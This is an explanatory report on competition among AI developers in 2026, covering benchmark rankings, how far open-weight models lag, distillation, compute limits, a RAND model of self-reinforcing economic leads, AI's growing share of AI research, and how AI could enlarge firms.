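Two years later, the leading companies were still close together, but their order had changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Anthropic had risen from fourth place in 2024 to first, and Moonshot had not been in the top four in 2024.

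The ranking on Epoch AI's own index was slightly different that month. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On this index, Google had matched Fable 5.1 less than two months after its release.

The market had not tipped toward a single firm by late 2026, but prices had changed. In 2024, many observers thought that developers barely covered the cost of running their models. By late 2026, that was no longer true of Anthropic.

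### Measuring the gap

Most measurements of a lead compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight models. Open-weight models affect how long a lead lasts because once a capable one exists, any company with enough chips can run it or sell access to it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model with the same score becoming available to download. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out since. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

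These figures measure how long a given level of ability was available only in closed models. Commercial competition came sooner, because Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it released the weights. Anthropic therefore had a commercial rival at the level of Fable 5.1 after 52 days.

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a similar back-and-forth, in which open models got close to a closed model and its developer then released a better one.

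Cybersecurity has a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, for Epoch AI in October 2026. It did about as well as the best closed models had done six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

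| Source | Ability tested | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so public tests may understate how far behind the followers are. Even careful testers can disagree about where the gap is widest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, rated an earlier Zhipu model level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February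 2026 model in cybersecurity, the area where its tests found Zhipu least far behind.

Unreleased models make the true gap uncertain. Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores privately before their public releases, and Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have much stronger models that they haven't released. Their private lead could be longer than three months, or shorter if Google or Moonshot has unreleased models too. Only the public gap matters to customers who want to buy access today, but the private gap matters more to a developer that plans to use its best model itself, and nobody outside can measure it.

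### How rivals catch up

Ideas spread even when companies try to keep them secret. Before ChatGPT came out, most AI developers published their methods freely. They have since become much more secretive, but a new product still reveals what is possible, and researchers talk to one another.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. But a leader with more money can also hire its rivals' best people. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A leader can also copy its rivals' published ideas as easily as they can copy its own.

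A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model that used it. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 in less time than that. It had probably done much of the work before Fable 5.1 came out, so copying the finished product can't fully explain how it caught up.

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A company asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model to improve several smaller models. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. A smaller model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and the smallest scored 33.8%, not much better than guessing. The smallest still scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1. Distillation can pass on a narrow skill cheaply, but a small model can't hold all the information in a large one.

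Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers, which is known as distillation. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, and around 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

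Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

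The technical evidence slightly favours the second view. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach a similar level with several times less computing power, but that probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of what the leader has. Models also need to learn from their own trial and error, and a rival's answers can't replace that. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model to steady work on data, algorithms and tools, and estimates that it cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

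Distillation also needs access to the stronger model. A developer that kept its best model in-house would prevent rivals from distilling it, so its lead might last longer than the public record suggests. Selling access to the model puts that lead at risk, because any customer could be helping a rival to copy it.

### Compute as a barrier to entry

A rival can learn an idea much faster than it can build a data centre. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Developers use most of their computing for experiments, so having less of it limits how many ideas a company can test as well as how large a model it can train.

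Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that a big Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Chinese developers can partly get round this by renting capacity abroad or smuggling chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but finds the longer run much harder to predict.

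Compute has mattered less so far than these numbers might suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and never more than 14. If around ten times as much compute gives a lead of only several months, staying ahead that way is expensive. But the ratio comes from two companies in one year, and Moonshot may have had more compute than those two.

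An early stock of chips also loses its importance quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that continued steadily, about half of the world's capacity at any time would be less than nine months old. A developer that secured plenty of chips in 2024 and then stopped buying would soon be short of them. Contracts for future capacity are therefore worth more to a leader than the chips it already has, and it has to keep finding money to pay for those contracts.

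The need for compute keeps out companies that can't afford it or can't legally buy the chips. It is much less of a barrier to Google, Meta or SpaceX, which can build their own data centres. Korinek and Vipra see xAI's quick rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier. Control of compute could therefore protect a small group of rich companies for years without giving any one of them a lasting lead over the others.

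### What a few months are worth

If AI improves faster, a lead of the same length means a bigger difference between models. Suppose the best model's work on a task becomes $5 more valuable every month. A rival that is four months behind offers work worth $20 less, so the leader can charge about $20 more. If progress doubles to $10 a month, the same four-month lag makes a difference of $40.

But the rival may also speed up by using AI to write code and run experiments. If it halves its delay to two months, the difference is back to $20. Faster progress helps the leader only if catching up doesn't speed up as much.

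Epoch AI's index offers a rough check. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind in October 2025. In the first months of 2026 they were four months, or 8 points, behind, so each month of lag corresponded to about 2 points in both periods. Progress may have quickened since then. Fable 5.1 scored 166 in the autumn, and Fable 5.2, released about two months later, scored 174. In early November, however, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

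A few months is also too short for slow projects such as the insurance software, and many customers don't need the best model. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

A short lead is most useful when its results outlast it. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous abilities of this kind. About five months after Anthropic announced its model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu's model could also build complete attacks.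 By then, according to Anthropic, the defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and those they fixed stayed fixed after Zhipu caught up. A developer could get a similarly lasting benefit by using its lead to speed up work on its next model.

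## When an early lead grows instead of shrinking

A developer could extend its lead by using its best model to build the next one faster. Having more customers might also help, because the developer can buy more chips and learn more from how people use its products. Meanwhile, rivals copy its ideas, hire its staff and raise their own money. The lead grows if the developer's advantages build up faster than its rivals catch up.

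Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model of this contest for RAND, an American research organisation. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to allow world domination. Sytsma's version concerns only income, and a country with such an advantage might never use it to dominate anyone.

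### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, *x*, is how much more productive the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader uses AI, and the hardware gap, *h*, is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Together with ordinary capital, these three gaps determine the gap in income per person, *y*.

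All the gaps are logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger than h)

Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

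The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. The other symbols describe what happens afterwards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
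| β | Learning from use: how much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.2 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about three and a half years as the follower catches up. If λx is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve even faster, as might happen if AI did AI research.

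### Learning from use

A lead can grow even if λx is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, so the first two equations shrink to:

Change in x = λx·x + β·z

Change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

The technology gap grows if learning from use adds more than the follower's catching up removes, which happens when z/x is greater than −λx/β. The deployment gap grows if better technology brings in new uses faster than the follower catches up on old ones, which happens when z/x is less than ρ/(−λz). Both gaps can grow together only if some value of z/x satisfies both conditions. That requires −λx/β to be smaller than ρ/(−λz), which rearranges to

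βρ > λxλz

A lead grows, however small, if the strength of the loop from use to quality and back to use is greater than the product of the two rates of catching up. If it is less than that product, even a huge lead eventually shrinks.

In Sytsma's illustrative "development flywheel" case, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04. If the two gaps start equal, each loses 0.2 of its size a year to catching up and gains 0.9 from the other, so both grow at a rate of 0.7 a year and double in about a year.

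Because the gaps are measured in logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. A leader that starts 10% ahead would be 21% ahead after a year and 46% ahead after two. After five years, its technology would be more than 20 times as productive as the follower's.

In the "scaling wall" case, both rates of catching up are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of β and ρ (0.005) is smaller than the product of the two rates (0.0625), so the lead shrinks by half about every four years.

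These cases differ mainly in β and ρ, which nobody has measured. A β of 0.9 is very high. At that value, an economy with twice its rival's deployment would improve its technology fast enough to gain more than 80% on the rival in a year from experience alone. Korinek and Vipra's view that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models suggests that β is much lower.

### When income buys hardware

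The leader also needs enough chips. In the flywheel case, the deployment gap soon exceeds the hardware gap, and from then on the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. The size of its lead then depends on how quickly it turns income into hardware.

If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap in this situation is x + h, and the equations become:

Change in x = λx·x + β·h

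Change in h = μ·x + (λh + μ)·h

The equations have the same form as before, with hardware in place of deployment, so the lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). Income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology, which raises income again. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because a poorer follower can't afford as many chips.

The table shows how fast the gaps would eventually grow or shrink in three of Sytsma's cases, both when hardware is plentiful and when it is the limiting factor. In the "stable gap" case, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

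| Case | Yearly growth of the gap, hardware plentiful | Yearly growth of the gap, hardware limited |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 70% | 15% |
| Stable gap | 13% | −2% |
| Scaling wall | −18% | −22% |

Limited hardware slows the feedback loop so much that the gap takes four and a half years to double instead of one. In the stable case, limited hardware makes the gap shrink instead of grow. But a gap that shrinks by 2% a year would take about 30 years to halve, which would look much like a permanent lead to the follower.

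The hardware loop needs a lot of investment. Sytsma matches the lowest value of μ, 0.003, to spending about 0.3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, close to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. The highest value, 0.1, corresponds to 10% of GDP, as in a wartime mobilisation. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.003, the lead grows only if β is above 13, but the highest value he considers is 1. Even with β at 1, μ would have to be above about 0.033 for the lead to grow, which means spending over 3% of GDP.

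### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table of symbols. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. Depending on the combination of head start and investment speed, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning the gaps tended to close. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

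In the remaining runs the lead grew, but slowly. On average, the leader was only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. To become a hundred times richer in that time from an equal start, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. Slow investment mostly delayed the extreme outcomes. So in this model, whether an early lead grows depends on the feedback, while the size of that lead affects how far ahead the leader gets.

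Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing. The hardware loop drove the growth in 80 others, and learning from use alone drove it in only two. Learning loops often started the growth, but the leader usually ran short of hardware before the gap became extreme. Runs with self-reinforcing technology also reached the hundredfold gap sooner, in a median of about 10 years compared with 14.5 for the others, according to a shorter summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

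These percentages depend on ranges that Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as the probability that a leader pulls away. He drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs started with self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted every other range but thought self-reinforcement had a 10% chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

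The top of the range for λx is partly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap between the two sides. If only a tenth of the speed-up remained, the highest λx would be about 0.2, and two in five draws would be self-reinforcing instead of five in eight.

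Sytsma presents the results as a map of what could happen, and they are useful as one. They show that a lead can grow without self-improving AI, but seldom to an extreme, even with generous assumptions about learning and investment. The equations are linear, so catching up doesn't get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, an endlessly growing lead could become a very large but finite one.

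### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. He tried two sets of policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and data centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

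| Follower's policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, no self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs without self-reinforcing technology, denial works well because it weakens several links in the loop at once, and even when it fails, it delays the hundredfold gap by several years. When technology is self-reinforcing, even strong denial delays the gap by little more than a year.

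That failure partly reflects how little Sytsma assumes the policies can achieve. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but the average self-reinforcing run starts with a λx of about 0.25, so the technology gap usually remains self-reinforcing. The simulation shows that a policy of this size is too small, not that no policy could work. The figures without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs.

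Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it begins early enough. The evidence is weaker for the other runs, where moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate at a fivefold gap, and strong denial works nearly as well if it starts somewhat later.

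Most of these policies are open only to governments. A software company that is falling behind can't stop the leader from buying chips, but it can ask a competition authority to intervene.

### While some tasks still need people

In the main model, AI can do everything people can do, so the leader can keep adding AI workers without running short of anything only humans provide. The model therefore describes a world in which human labour is obsolete, not the transition period.

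In an appendix, Sytsma lets AI and human labour be imperfect substitutes. Suppose AI supplies *A* times as much labour as people do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the economy uses 1% more AI, its total effective labour rises by *s* per cent, where

s = A^ε / (1 + A^ε) and ε = (σ − 1)/σ

He finds that people slow the feedback while AI is scarce, but that this effect disappears as AI becomes the larger part of the workforce. He concludes that imperfect substitution "does not necessarily prevent" a decisive economic advantage.

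The brake disappears only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, ε is negative and the same formula gives the opposite result.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 times as much | 0.91% | 0.76% | 0.09% |
| 100 times as much | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.01% |

The earlier worked example used an elasticity of 0.5, and in it people kept most of the income as long as only they could do some of the tasks. Under that assumption, a leader with plenty of AI gains almost nothing from adding more of the same kind. To pull further ahead, it has to automate some of the tasks that people still do or make those people more productive.

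The appendix also keeps a simplification that favours the leader. In its model, better technology raises the productivity of human and AI workers equally, so a technology gap has its full effect on the income gap even if human tasks are scarce. In practice, better AI may do little for tasks that only people can do, and these bottlenecks could limit a leader's income more than the appendix implies.

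A lead in technology could still grow during this time. A developer might learn a lot from its users and keep building better AI models while its customers' output rose slowly. Its lead would then bring in less income than Sytsma's main model predicts, and the loop from income to hardware would be weaker.

### Companies that sell to their rivals

The model also treats each economy as one producer that keeps what it earns. It leaves out market power and trade in goods and services between the two economies. But an AI developer sells its technology to thousands of other companies, some of which compete with it.

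The loop that makes an early lead grow is weaker if customers keep most of the value that AI creates, as they may, because the income gap between a developer and everyone else can then stay small. It is also weaker if customers don't share their data, because the developer then can't learn from their use of the model.

A developer may even speed up its rivals' research. *My picture of the present in AI* mentions the possibility that most people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models as part of a deal over compute. If so, Anthropic is sharing some of the research advantage of having a better model with a rival.

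Companies also catch up with each other faster than Sytsma's economies do. If a developer's technical lead halves every six months and its lead in customers halves every year, λx is about −1.4, λz is about −0.7, and their product is about 0.96. Learning from use could then sustain the lead only if β and ρ were both close to 1, the top of his range. ρ might be higher for companies than for countries, because a business can move its work to a better model in weeks, while a country may take years to change how its economy works. But customers can also leave just as easily when a rival improves.

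The hardware loop looks stronger at first for companies than for countries, because a developer can spend a far larger share of its income on compute. Anthropic, for example, spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for research in the first half of 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says revenue drives this kind of loop because it pays for more compute. He puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times.

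Those growth rates also count against the idea that an early lead sustains itself. OpenAI had an early lead in revenue, so it should have gained the most from the loop from income to hardware, but Anthropic overtook it. One reason such a loop can fail is that companies can fund hardware from sources other than AI sales. Investors can pay for a follower's chips if they expect it to catch up, and Google can pay for its own with profits from search. In Sytsma's model, the follower's hardware depends on its current income, so it can't raise money based on expected future success.

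Learning from use and buying hardware could still help a few leading companies stay ahead of smaller ones, but they give little reason to expect one leading developer to outrun another with similar funding. For that to happen, progress in the technology would probably have to speed up further progress, most likely through AI doing AI research.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems are increasingly automating the work of building their successors. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering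 on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

Claude is best at research tasks with a clear goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test in which a model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

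AI can also take on a whole project if people define it first. Anthropic had a group of agents research whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

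How well models decide what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier, 51% of the time. Because the test only covered poor human choices, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall, but it does show that newer models are improving.

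### From faster work to faster progress

When AI speeds up engineering, overall progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the autumn's evidence, estimated that AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect shrinks at each step because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress in AI.

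Researchers disagree about how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall AI progress. In a poll in March, the median member of Anthropic's research teams thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity boost roughly ten times as large as the one AI provided. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that progress would double if research labour became about five times as fast.

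METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

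This is better evidence than a poll of employees, but the estimate is very uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

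Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic had already reached it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

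### Compute and experiments as limits

Researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work. An AI that thinks of a hundred promising changes to a model in an hour may have to wait weeks to test them all. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to show how this limits the benefit of extra labour:

Software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

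To double its rate of progress, a company needs about 3.5 times as much research labour if its compute stays the same, but only twice as much if its compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that this compute causes part of the resulting speed-up. When he counts that part separately, AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

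He doesn't dispute that Anthropic sped up, or that AI gave it a reason to spend more. His argument affects whether a lead can grow, because compute costs money and takes time to install. A developer that needs more chips for every increase in research speed again depends on the hardware loop. Its lead then grows over poor rivals, but not necessarily over rich ones, which can buy the same chips.

Under Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labour could make up for any shortage of compute. But if experiments are a true bottleneck, extra labour can't do this, and research speed will eventually depend almost entirely on how many experiments a company can run. AI might loosen that limit by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. Anthropic lists a shortage of chips or electricity among the things that could stall progress. It also expects human review to become a bottleneck if people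 can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. According to a later clarification quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

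These statements are consistent if developers use most of their compute to discover methods and much less to train the finished model. A lead would then consist largely of knowledge that takes a lot of compute to find but fairly little to use. It could disappear quickly if an employee took the method to a rival, but could last much longer if the company kept the method secret. This helps explain why Anthropic removed so much from METR's report.

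### When rivals speed up too

Using AI for research widens a developer's lead only if it helps that developer more than its rivals. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI doubles its research speed. If the follower gets no such help, the leader will be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the old pace. If the follower gets the same help three months after the leader, the lead grows to only six months at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in three months because it also works twice as fast.

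OpenAI seems to be speeding up as well. It published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Its models may not be improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out later training and doesn't directly measure useful ability. But a change this large makes it unlikely that Anthropic alone has found a way to accelerate.

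If AI keeps speeding up research for everyone, a steady three-month lead will produce a growing gap in ability. In Sytsma's equations this would look like self-reinforcing technology, even though the follower would still reach each level of ability three months after the leader.

To pull away from its rivals, a developer would need its lead to make its progress faster than theirs, and to keep making it faster. That is more likely if the developer uses its best model in-house, keeps its methods secret, and has enough compute to test the ideas the model produces. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that such runaway progress may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It also finds that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. The close public rankings of late 2026 are evidence against a runaway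 lead in the models developers sell, but such a lead would appear first in the models they keep in-house.

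## Gains to early users, large firms and leading countries

A company can gain power from AI models without training them. If competition keeps models cheap, much of the benefit goes to the businesses that use them, and a business that uses them early and well could outgrow its competitors. Large companies might gain the most, because AI could remove one of the main disadvantages of being large.

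### Why AI could make firms bigger

The head office of a café chain can't know everything its managers know, such as what the regulars like or which supplier delivers late in bad weather. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge behind good decisions is scattered among many people and often hard to put into words. He concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

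In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can store and copy, for example by learning experts' rules of thumb from transcripts of their work. It also lets a head office process far more of that data than its staff could read.

They set this out in a mathematical model of a head office and its branch managers. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever owns a branch decides what the contract leaves open. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. The head office, on the other hand, can make everyone's work more valuable by running the branches together. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, she should own the café, since the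 head office can't use it without her. If the knowledge can move, central ownership creates more value whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here *N* is the number of branches and *K* is the number of branches whose information the head office can process. λ is how many times more valuable a person's effort becomes when the head office coordinates the branches. α is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that remains if she works without the head office.

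In a chain of 100 cafés with an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet the condition if the head office can keep track of only 10 cafés. The figure falls to 2.4 if it can keep track of 50, and to 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. Central ownership can sometimes be better even below these figures, but they show how a small benefit from coordination could become decisive once AI can process reports from every branch.

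Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less independence. The profits would go to the owners of the large firms, which may be retailers or insurers rather than AI developers.

### Evidence from earlier technology

Ordinary computers have already had some of this effect. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock.

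The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that companies that invested heavily in information technology grew, mainly in sales rather than staff, and that large software investments predicted later gains in market share.

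This history fits their argument, but it is weak evidence about AI. National chains were opening stores in new places over the same decades, and investment firms were buying up small businesses to combine them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

They also expect some decisions to stay local. People are still better than machines at reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases where data is scarce. Some decisions must be made faster than a signal can travel to a data centre and back. The law may require a licensed doctor or pilot to decide, and competition authorities can block mergers. People may also want a human judge.

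The main argument assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that centralisation may not rise steadily before AI reaches that point, because quick local decisions are especially useful in times of upheaval. A case from the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco shows how much knowledge people still hold. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one engineer with four AI agents finished a project meant for four people in half the planned time. The researchers concluded that the limits were the engineer's knowledge of the bank and the quality of the written instructions, not the AI's ability. The study covers a single project, and most of the researchers work for the bank.

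### Organisations with AI workforces

Hadshar describes a more extreme possible outcome in her 80,000 Hours interview, in which some companies and governments would have AI systems equivalent to millions of efficient workers who never stop. These organisations would in effect become 10 or 100 times larger, while those without such systems would stay the same size.

Her scenario depends on unequal access. If AI made everyone more capable to the same degree, she says, there would be less reason to worry about concentrated power. But she expects rich organisations to have better models and more compute, and thinks slow adoption elsewhere will widen the gap.

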